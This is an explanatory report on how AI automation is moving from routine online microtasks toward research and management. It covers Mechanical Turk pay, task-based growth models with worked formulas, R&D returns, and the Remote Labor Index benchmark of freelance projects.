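# From automating routine online tasks to automating research and corporate decisions

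## Routine online tasks, research and management: what is being compared

Automation means having machines do work that people would otherwise do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it from factory work and fixed clerical procedures to writing, image work, programming and analysis. Much of the evidence on how far this has gone comes from work that a buyer can order by the piece, such as labeling a photograph, editing a video or drafting a memo. But the largest economic hopes and fears concern research and development (R&D) and the running of companies. That work is hard to divide into separate tasks and hard to grade, so it is also hard to measure how much it differs from piecework.

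A task is a piece of work with a definable input and output, such as translating a page. A job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for the result. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff. A verifiable task is one whose success anyone can check quickly and objectively, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Consequential work is work whose results change what many other people can produce, chiefly R&D and high-level business decisions. Transformative AI is AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, though formal definitions differ on how to make that comparison precise.

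### Work by the piece

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the clearest example of piecework. The online marketplace opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job, lists surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation among its tasks. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the company built the service because people did many things far better than computers, such as identifying objects in a photo or transcribing audio.

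In an example from Amazon, a company with 10,000 images to sort could post 10,000 microtasks instead of hiring a sorter. Each would take seconds or minutes, and hundreds of people could work on them at once. Workers did not need to know about the other images or why the company wanted them sorted. To check quality, the company (the "requester") could send the same image to several workers and compare their answers. The requester also set the price, and Amazon's *Pricing* listed a 20% fee on top of it, plus another 20% when ten or more people were to do the same task. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester.

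Pay was low. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed logs from a browser plug-in that 2,676 workers had chosen to install, covering 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but the requesters who paid least posted far more work. Workers also spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected and starting tasks they never submitted. People who install a wage tracker may not be typical of the site, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Pay for such work in the United States seems to have risen since. A more recent survey of 160 American data workers by the CWA, a communications workers' union,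 found a median of $15 an hour. However, two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for idle time.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. The closure notice in Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) covers final payments and refunds but gives no reason, so the closure alone is weak evidence that AI is now doing the work.

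Better evidence that AI could do some routine online work dates from 2023. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) collected 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate users' posts. They gave the same instructions to trained political science students, Mechanical Turk workers whom Amazon had rated as top performers, and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation, to harder ones, such as which of fourteen policy frames it used. An answer counted as correct when it matched the students' answer. On that measure, ChatGPT beat the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a third of a cent per label, or one-thirtieth of their price.

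ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs at its default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, against 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. This comparison overstates ChatGPT's advantage a little, since two runs of one model have more in common than two people do. Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts where both students had agreed, and on one batch of new tweets ChatGPT got a yes-or-no question right just 59% of the time. Most follow-up studies found similar results, but in one of those collected in *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task out of three and only matched them on the other two.

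Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the study is dated, but its division of work is still instructive. ChatGPT was tested only on applying the labels, not on the research that came before. The researchers had decided that arguments over content moderation were worth studying, invented most of the categories, written the codebook and trained the students. They had also dropped several questions after finding that they did not work on newspaper articles.

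### What sets research and management apart

A microtask comes with a set question, but researchers and managers have to work out what the question is, and much of their value lies in picking a good one. This makes their work hard to describe. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010), in a draft of *Does Management Matter?*, cite a well-known model of firm size by the economist Robert Lucas, who left the tasks of managers blank and assumed only that "whatever managers do, some do it better than others". A task needs a definable input and output, and it is not obvious what those would be for deciding which product line to close.

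Feedback is also slower than for routine tasks such as labeling photographs, where two people's labels can be compared as soon as both arrive. For research, Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, cite one study that put the median delay between a firm's R&D and the resulting product at about three years, and another that put the delay between academic research and higher productivity in the relevant industry at about 20 years. Anyone who wants to grade an AI system's choice of research project by its outcome, or train a system on such outcomes, must therefore wait years or settle for an expert's opinion of the proposal.

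Some work also depends on context that nobody has written down. People can ride bicycles and make compelling arguments without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor and Thompson point out that software long couldn't do such things because it needed explicit rules. Modern AI learns from examples instead, so they think this barrier is now much lower. That seems right for skills with plenty of recorded examples, but it is less clear for facts specific to one laboratory or firm, such as which instrument drifts on humid days or which customer will tolerate a late delivery. If only a few people know those facts and none of them has written them down, a model has no examples to learn from, and someone has to give it the facts or a way to discover them.

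Mistakes in research and management also do more harm. One wrong label among 10,000 costs a few cents, and checking it against a second worker's answer can reveal the error. A research team that pursues the wrong idea may lose years, and a bad decision at the top of a company commits everyone below to carrying it out.

Routine online tasks and management also differ in who is responsible for the result. A Mechanical Turk worker submitted an answer, and the requester was responsible for what followed. Senior managers remain responsible for their decisions, so owners choose people they trust. In the Indian textile firms that Bloom and colleagues studied, only members of the owning family held senior posts, because the owners feared that outsiders would steal, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices. A firm could add a factory only if it had a trusted relative to run it,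 even if capable outsiders were available. Owners might have the same objection to an AI system good enough to run purchasing, or they might accept it because it was easier to audit.

These are differences of degree. Researchers spend plenty of their week on tasks as well defined as any on Mechanical Turk, such as labelling tweets, and a single job often includes both routine and consequential work.

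### Why this work outweighs its wage bill

Public and private spending on R&D in the United States has averaged about 2.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Automating research would therefore save only a modest amount in salaries, but Jones and Summers show with a one-line calculation that these savings understate its value.

Suppose a country stopped all innovation for a year and then picked up exactly where it had left off. It would save one year's R&D, or 2.7% of GDP. But every later advance would arrive a year late, so income per person would be lower by one year's growth, about 1.8%, in every year from then on. To add up losses that stretch into the future, economists apply a discount rate, which makes a dollar next year count for a little less than a dollar today. At a rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05,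 or 36% of a year's GDP. With g for growth, r for the discount rate and x / y for the share of GDP that goes to R&D, the ratio of benefit to cost is:

(g / r) ÷ (x / y) = (0.018 / 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

On average, a dollar of R&D yields roughly $13 of benefit. Most of it goes to people other than the firm that paid, such as users, imitators and later inventors who build on the idea.

The baseline makes some generous assumptions, chiefly that R&D causes all growth in income per person and that the benefits arrive at once. Jones and Summers relax these one at a time. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, which they consider extremely conservative, the return falls to $4.9. If new ideas produce benefits only once firms have built them into new machines and buildings, and the cost of that investment is included, it falls to $4.0. Other corrections raise the figure, because GDP leaves out much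 of the gain in health and because other countries benefit too. Even by the low estimates, research is worth several times what it costs.

The calculation cannot show how much a sudden large supply of AI researchers would add. The $13 is an average return over all R&D, and the return from extra researchers could be much lower, because some would duplicate existing projects and others would find the easier discoveries already made.

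Management has been studied in a rarer way, through a randomised experiment in large firms. In 2008 researchers recruited 17 textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants among them, and randomly assigned the firms to two groups. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes the design. An international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing every plant and gave each one recommendations. It then spent four more months, at about 15 days a month, helping the plants of 11 firms adopt 38 practices, such as keeping the factory floor clear, recording defects by type and reviewing them daily, and paying performance bonuses. These practices were already standard in factories in the United States, Europe and Japan.

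Productivity in the treated plants rose by 16.6% within the first year, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 per plant per year. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant, half the consultants' normal rate. At double that price, a plant would still have earned back the fee in about six months. The published version of *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert et al., 2013) also reports that the treated firms opened more plants within three years. The sample was small, and the firms were badly run to begin with, so a well-managed factory would presumably gain less. Still, a few consultants changed how a plant with many workers operated, and the payoff had little to do with how many hours they billed.

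The comparison plants are also relevant to the question of AI. They received the diagnosis and the recommendations too, but typically did not take up the more complex practices. Writing a competent report is a task, and the report alone achieved much less than having someone on site for months to make sure people acted on it. Ignorance was only part of the reason the owners had not acted earlier. Many had never heard of some practices or did not believe they would be profitable, but Bloom and colleagues also describe directors who kept meaning to make changes and never found the time, and families whose quarrels paralysed the firm. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices. Managers had left and directors had lacked time. The treated plants still used clearly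 more of the practices than the comparison plants, with a gap of 19.7 percentage points according to one of the researchers on a World Bank blog. Software that wrote better reports could have supplied the missing information, but it is harder to see how it would have settled the family quarrels.

### Four questions that people run together

People often confuse four questions about AI and work: whether AI can do a task, whether it can do the whole job, whether people use it, and whether the economy changes as a result. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

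Gilardi and colleagues answered the question about the task for labelling tweets, and their study shows how much of the job lay outside that task. The owners of the Indian firms had not adopted profitable methods that had been standard abroad for decades, which shows how far use can lag behind availability. On the question about the economy, Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that looked equally threatened when computers arrived. Over about four decades in the United States, the wages of accounting clerks rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and the wages of inventory clerks fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but Autor and Thompson argue that accounting clerks lost the simple part of their work and inventory clerks lost the difficult part. A forecaster in 1980 who knew exactly how much of each job computers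 would absorb, but not which part, could easily have got both outcomes wrong.

Tests can easily overstate or understate AI's ability to do a task. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews several tests of AI on paid work. In one task from OpenAI's GDPval, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and the price list, and no irrelevant files. A human account manager would have to find the right documents among many others, and perhaps call the client to ask what they really wanted, so a high score on such tasks overstates how much of the job a model could take over. The first round of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, understated what models could do. Its projects had taken people 29 hours on average, but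 the testers gave the models one hour, on machines that lacked much of the relevant software. They later extended the limit and installed more programs, though Photoshop still would not run on the desktop machines.

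## What economic theory says about automating some tasks but not others

Even if we could test perfectly which tasks AI can do, we would not know how much more a laboratory, a firm or a country could produce with it. If AI writes all of a company's code but the directors still take six months to decide what to build, the gain may be small. Economists study this problem with task models, in which output requires many tasks and either people or machines do each one.

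### A worked example

Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and ten workers do one each. If yᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, total output Y is:

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is very high, the tasks are interchangeable and only the total amount of work matters. When σ is close to zero, the scarcest task limits output. For example, a carmaker with a thousand engines and forty wheels can make only ten cars. When σ is between zero and one, extra work on one task helps a little, but even an infinite amount cannot raise output past a limit set by the other tasks.

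At σ = 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/yᵢ across all tasks. With one unit of work on each of the ten tasks, output is 1. If AI then does unlimited amounts of five of the tasks for free, 1/yᵢ falls to 0 for those five and stays at 1 for the other five. The average is now 0.5, so output is 2.

That assumes the five displaced workers stop working. If they instead join the other five and are just as good at the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets two workers. Then 1/yᵢ is 0.5 for five tasks and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25 and output is 4.

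In general, when a share s of equally weighted tasks becomes unlimited and σ is below one, output rises by these factors:

- if workers cannot move: (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))
- if workers can move: (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers cannot move | σ = 0.5, workers can move | σ = 0.3, workers cannot move | σ = 0.3, workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
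| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most because output depends on the share of tasks left to people. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers do not move between tasks, output doubles each time that share halves. Automating the first 50% of tasks therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from 98% to 99%.

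Whether workers can move depends partly on how much time they have. A displaced programmer cannot rewire a house next month, but over a few decades people train for different work, so the "cannot move" columns are closer to the short run. The value of σ matters even more. If σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential, and unlimited output on just one task would make total output unlimited.

### Why some estimates are below one percent

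Published estimates for the near future can be far smaller. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, put the gain in productivity at about 0.66% over ten years in total. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. He used a result known as Hulten's theorem. When some tasks become a little cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's work and save about 14.4% of its cost:

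0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is consistent with the task model, which gives the same result for small improvements whatever the value of σ. The results differ mainly because the inputs are different. If AI could do unlimited amounts of the same 4.6% of tasks, the formulas above with σ = 0.5 would give a gain of 4.8% if workers stayed in their current tasks, or 9.9% if they moved to others. A gain of 100% or more would require AI to take over a far larger share of the work.

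Acemoglu's estimate is more dated than his method, because he drew his inputs from studies of early generative AI and models have improved a great deal since. Even at the time, Aghion and Bunel used similar reasoning but questioned some of his empirical choices, and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his rate (cited in Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*).

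The method also leaves out discoveries. It values existing tasks at their cost, so it doesn't count a drug that nobody would otherwise have found. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a fair objection to this omission. Its claim that wider use of computing-heavy research methods could by itself double productivity growth is speculative.

### Weak links in the whole economy

A weak link is a task that AI cannot yet do and that limits the output of all the work connected to it. In the Indian textile mills described earlier, one weak link was the directors' time, and more reports from consultants would not have given them more of it.

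Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked how growing automation could fit with the steady growth rates of the past. Part of the answer is the Baumol effect. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and whatever remains hard to automate makes up a growing share of the economy. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, farming once made up 90% of GDP and, after mechanisation, makes up 0.8%. Further progress in farming machinery therefore adds little to overall growth now.

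Jones and Tonetti apply the "cannot move" formula to AI, using each kind of work's share of GDP as s. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If AI could do unlimited amounts of everything software does now, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

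These calculations assume that the displaced office workers remain idle. If they moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same model at σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. That would be enormous by historical standards, but a one-time rise in income rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

Some evidence supports the preference for a low σ. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour that range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital look like a better replacement for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks. They add that if computing could easily make up for other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3%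 in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), also observes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

The history of computers is good evidence about σ but poor evidence about s, because computers became extremely good at a limited set of tasks while people kept doing the rest. Someone who expects AI to take over most of those remaining tasks can accept every one of these estimates of σ and still forecast rapid growth.

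History also suggests that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their machines kept improving at existing tasks, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The gain from automating a task came after the switch, as machines improved each year and people barely did. The switch itself saved the firm little, because a firm typically replaces a worker once the machine costs about the same. AI could be different if it went from useless at a task to far cheaper than a person in one step, since firms would then gain at once.

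The 87% figure relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT, which the two economists asked how many tasks each industry had automated in each decade. When they halved the pace of automation in ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no support for the finding.

In one simulation, automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks could never be automated,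 unlimited output on the other 95% would raise total output about 3.6 times, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the final 5%.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Disagreement about timing matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. The simulations cannot settle when automation will happen, because they take its pace from past decades.

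### When one bad task spoils the rest

The models so far measure how much work gets done. In some work the quality of each task matters more, and doing a lot of mediocre work doesn't help. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although thousands of other parts worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-ring. His model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together. If ten tasks each go right 99% of the time, the whole succeeds about 90% of the time. If one of them drops to 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, the whole succeeds only about 46% of the time.

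This helps explain why a small improvement in choosing which drug to develop can be worth more than a large saving on routine tasks. It is also a reason to be slow to hand such choices to a system, even one that is usually right.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people have limited time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others better. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. A worker who splits the time evenly produces 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, and output is 10 times the machine's quality. Output therefore stays at 25 even if the machine's quality is only 2.5, half of what the worker managed on that task. Tests that compare AI with a person one task at a time would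 miss the improvement in the worker's other task.

The same reasoning makes it hard to predict job losses from the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb show that partial automation can raise workers' income, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Gans's essay for Agglomerations, *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling. The effect on the manager's pay depends on whether the saved hours go into something that was limiting the business.

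Where the automated steps fall in a process also matters. If AI can do steps two, three and four, a person hands work over and takes it back once, but if AI can do steps two, five and eight, the person has to do this three times. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with this.

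### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the task model to research. A laboratory has a fixed budget and wants to make as much progress as possible towards a goal such as cheaper solar cells or longer lives. The work consists of many tasks, including choosing a question, running experiments, analysing data and writing up results. Machines, meaning anything from a microscope or centrifuge to an AI model, already do some of these tasks.

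His results depend on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), which is another way of writing σ. His main example uses θ = −1, which is the same as σ = 0.5. He takes that value from his work with Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median estimate was about −1. That work compared teams with different members, so applying the estimate to machines is an assumption.

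If machines account for a third of research spending, making them 1% better speeds up research by about a third of 1%. Further improvements add less and less, because other tasks become the constraint. If today's research machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. AI could not improve all of those machines. For example, a better model does not make a telescope bigger. If AI could do half of the machine tasks, the limit would be 1/(5/6)² = 1.44 times today's pace. The squares appear because the laboratory can shift its budget to the tasks that remain scarce, as in the "workers can move" case above.

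Taking over tasks that people do now has a much larger effect. Let ρ be the share of those tasks that people keep and λ the factor by which machines improve. If machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of the spending, the speed of research relative to today is:

[2ρ/3 + (2 − ρ)/(3√λ)]^(−2)

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
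|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | unlimited |

Even infinitely capable AI achieves little while people keep most of their tasks. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, which no level of ability can produce until AI takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Automation also achieves little unless machines become much better. If machines with today's average advantage over people did every task, the pace would only slightly more than double, because machines cost money too. Automating 90% of human tasks with machines ten times better than today's would give a 14-fold acceleration. The often-quoted figure of 225 is the upper limit for automating that share, however capable the machines become.

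Some past breakthroughs sped up one task far more than the work it was part of. Inverting a large matrix is a routine step in statistics. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) says that doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer takes about a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast, and Jones notes that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one step in designing drugs, but a drug still has to be tested in cells, animals and people.

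The bottleneck model, in which the weakest part limits the whole, may fit the choice of hypotheses least well. A research programme can survive ninety-nine bad ideas if its researchers recognise that the hundredth is good. Better choices can also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs, so skill at one task makes up for scarcity in another. If AI were unusually good at choosing hypotheses, a fixed value of θ would understate its effect. The gain would still depend on how quickly researchers could tell which ideas were good, which can take years in medicine.

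The speed-up will therefore differ by field. In pure mathematics and software design, thinking accounts for nearly all the tasks, and very capable AI could speed up progress many times over. The gain would be smaller in drug development and particle physics, which depend much more on physical experiments. The table shows only the first effect of better AI. The later effect on growth will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, as much of the evidence suggests. Even if a few fields progress quickly, the slow ones could still hold back the economy, a problem Jones calls a double bottleneck.

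### Research or everything else?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating R&D, even though automating all R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Many AI company leaders instead expect most of the benefit of AI to come through research.

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that by official estimates, and public R&D contributed a similar amount by Epoch AI's estimate. Together they account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening (more equipment and buildings per worker), and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

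This probably understates the contribution of research, since firms bought more equipment partly because research had made it worth buying. Improving management is also consequential work, so its contribution is no reason to expect more from automating routine tasks. Research still looks like a good investment even at the low figure. Replacing 1.8% with 0.4% in the formula by Jones and Summers lowers the return on a dollar of R&D from about $13 to about $3.

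Epoch AI also estimates that 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, while 1% more R&D raises it by about 0.12%. But the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a 1% increase in all labour costs about 20 times as much. If AI supplied work worth 5% of the wage bill, spreading that work across the economy would raise output by about 3%. Using it all for research would double research labour and, if R&D grew in step, eventually raise output by nearly 9%.

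On these figures, the first AI workers do more good in research, but this advantage shrinks as their number grows. Once AI did about three-quarters as much work as people do now, it would do more good spread across the economy. The calculation overstates the benefit of research, which would also need more equipment and takes years to produce results. It also applies estimates based on small changes to very large ones. Still, it suggests that the two sides may be assuming different amounts of AI.

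They may also be picturing different kinds of value. Epoch AI points out that companies have less reason to use AI for research because most of the benefit goes to others. That is a good reason to expect most AI revenue to come from ordinary work, but it also means revenue will understate the value of research to everyone else.

Growth theory gives more reason to expect broad automation to speed up growth when it includes physical production. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider machines that can do all the work of making goods, including more machines. The number of machines can then grow without more workers, and economic growth speeds up dramatically even if people still do all the research. Scarce land and minerals would slow this down, but if they account for only 5% of the economy, long-run growth still rises more than tenfold. The effect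 of automating research alone is less certain, because research may run into its own limits. These results support Epoch AI's view for a future with capable robots, but they apply much less to automating office work while people still build the factories.

The case for automating research is stronger over long periods. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from "inventions in the method of invention", which make research more efficient and keep producing gains. An AI system that only drafted invoices would belong to the first group, and one that helped design better batteries could belong to the second.

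Part of the dispute is about which work AI will be able to do first. Epoch AI examined a standard list of 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. The others involved things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI concludes that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already have taken over much ordinary work. This argument is persuasive for laboratory science but weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

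### AI that improves AI

The strongest reply to the case for broad automation is that automated AI research could speed itself up. AI systems doing research might find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would find further improvements. AI companies also have good reasons to automate this work early, because they understand it better than any other job, the people who do it are expensive, and few regulations restrict it.

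Epoch AI considers this kind of runaway loop about as likely as not if progress depends only on research effort. It doubts that it does, because AI research also requires computing power to test ideas. Inference Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times faster. It adds that automated researchers would run on the same scarce chips as the experiments. A copy whose ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers might therefore use computing power worth more than its contribution.

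How much this matters depends on how well research effort can make up for missing experiments, and Epoch AI knows of no good estimate. It borrows a value of σ = 0.7 from American manufacturing, where σ measures how easily labour and equipment replace each other. Under the "cannot move" formula, if research effort and experiments each accounted for half the cost, unlimited research effort would speed up progress by a factor of 2 at σ = 0.5, about 5 at σ = 0.7 and about 500 at σ = 0.9. Manufacturing data are weak evidence for the value of σ in research, and measured speed-ups at AI companies such as Anthropic are more relevant. AI might also make experiments less of a limit by designing more informative ones or better chips, although the chips would still have to be manufactured.

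The two views are also partly compatible. If faster AI research brought forward the automation of ordinary work by a year, the economy would gain an extra year of the benefits from that automation. In a count by occupation, nearly all of this gain would appear under ordinary work, even though faster research caused it.

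## Tests on freelance projects and professional assignments

The formulas in the previous section require an estimate of how much work AI can already do. One way to estimate this is to give a model a paid assignment and compare its work with a professional's. The broadest such test on freelance work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, published in October 2025. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Models did well much earlier on tests built from office assignments, partly because those assignments are easier to hand over.

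### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. To collect the projects, the researchers advertised in more than forty of the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. A few dozen projects came from elsewhere, mainly from people who had published their work online.

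Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Those averages work out to a little over $20 an hour, so the work is skilled but not highly paid. The professionals reported the times and prices themselves.

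Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance work that required physical labour, a team, conversations with the client or access to the client's live systems. They also left out work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that evaluators could not view in a web browser. They dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects.

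The final set covers 23 categories, with a lot of video, graphic design, audio, architecture, game development and computer-aided design (CAD). It includes some data analysis, consulting and contract law, but no project management or product management.

Three trained evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the work ordered. They excuse a minor omission by the AI if the professional's version has a similar one. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

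The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed in the first round, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence that the grading was reliable. Team members re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded 50 random projects and found no AI work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of only 50, wrongful rejections could still affect up to 5.8% of projects, more than twice the best score at the time.

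### One project from brief to verdict

One client wanted a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment. The client supplied a scanned official floor plan, photographs and some extra measurements, and asked for three bathroom designs, each with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position. Each design needed at least three realistic images, a sheet showing the materials and an editable 3D model.

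The client also wanted six furniture layouts. The designer had to choose the best one and draw its lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes, along with a plan for installing the toilet. Finally, the designer had to trace the scanned plan to scale in CAD. The scan was in metres, but the furniture plans had to be in feet and inches.

These steps are ordinary for an interior designer, but all the drawings have to show the same apartment, so a door moved in one has to be moved in the others. In the first round of tests, 14.8% of AI submissions contained inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next.

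The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, compares three newer models on this project. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but its work still fell short of what a client would accept as finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for a design that builders couldn't use.

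AI did better on projects with a single kind of output. Even in the first round, some systems succeeded at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing advertisements and coding interactive charts.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, so they were cheaper than average. Across all systems, about 18% of submissions had corrupt or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

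By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The US government restricted access to the model on June 12, three days after its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, so testers could evaluate it on only 218 of the 240 projects. It succeeded on 35 of those, or 16.1%. A second published score, 14.6%, counts the other 22 projects as failures, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

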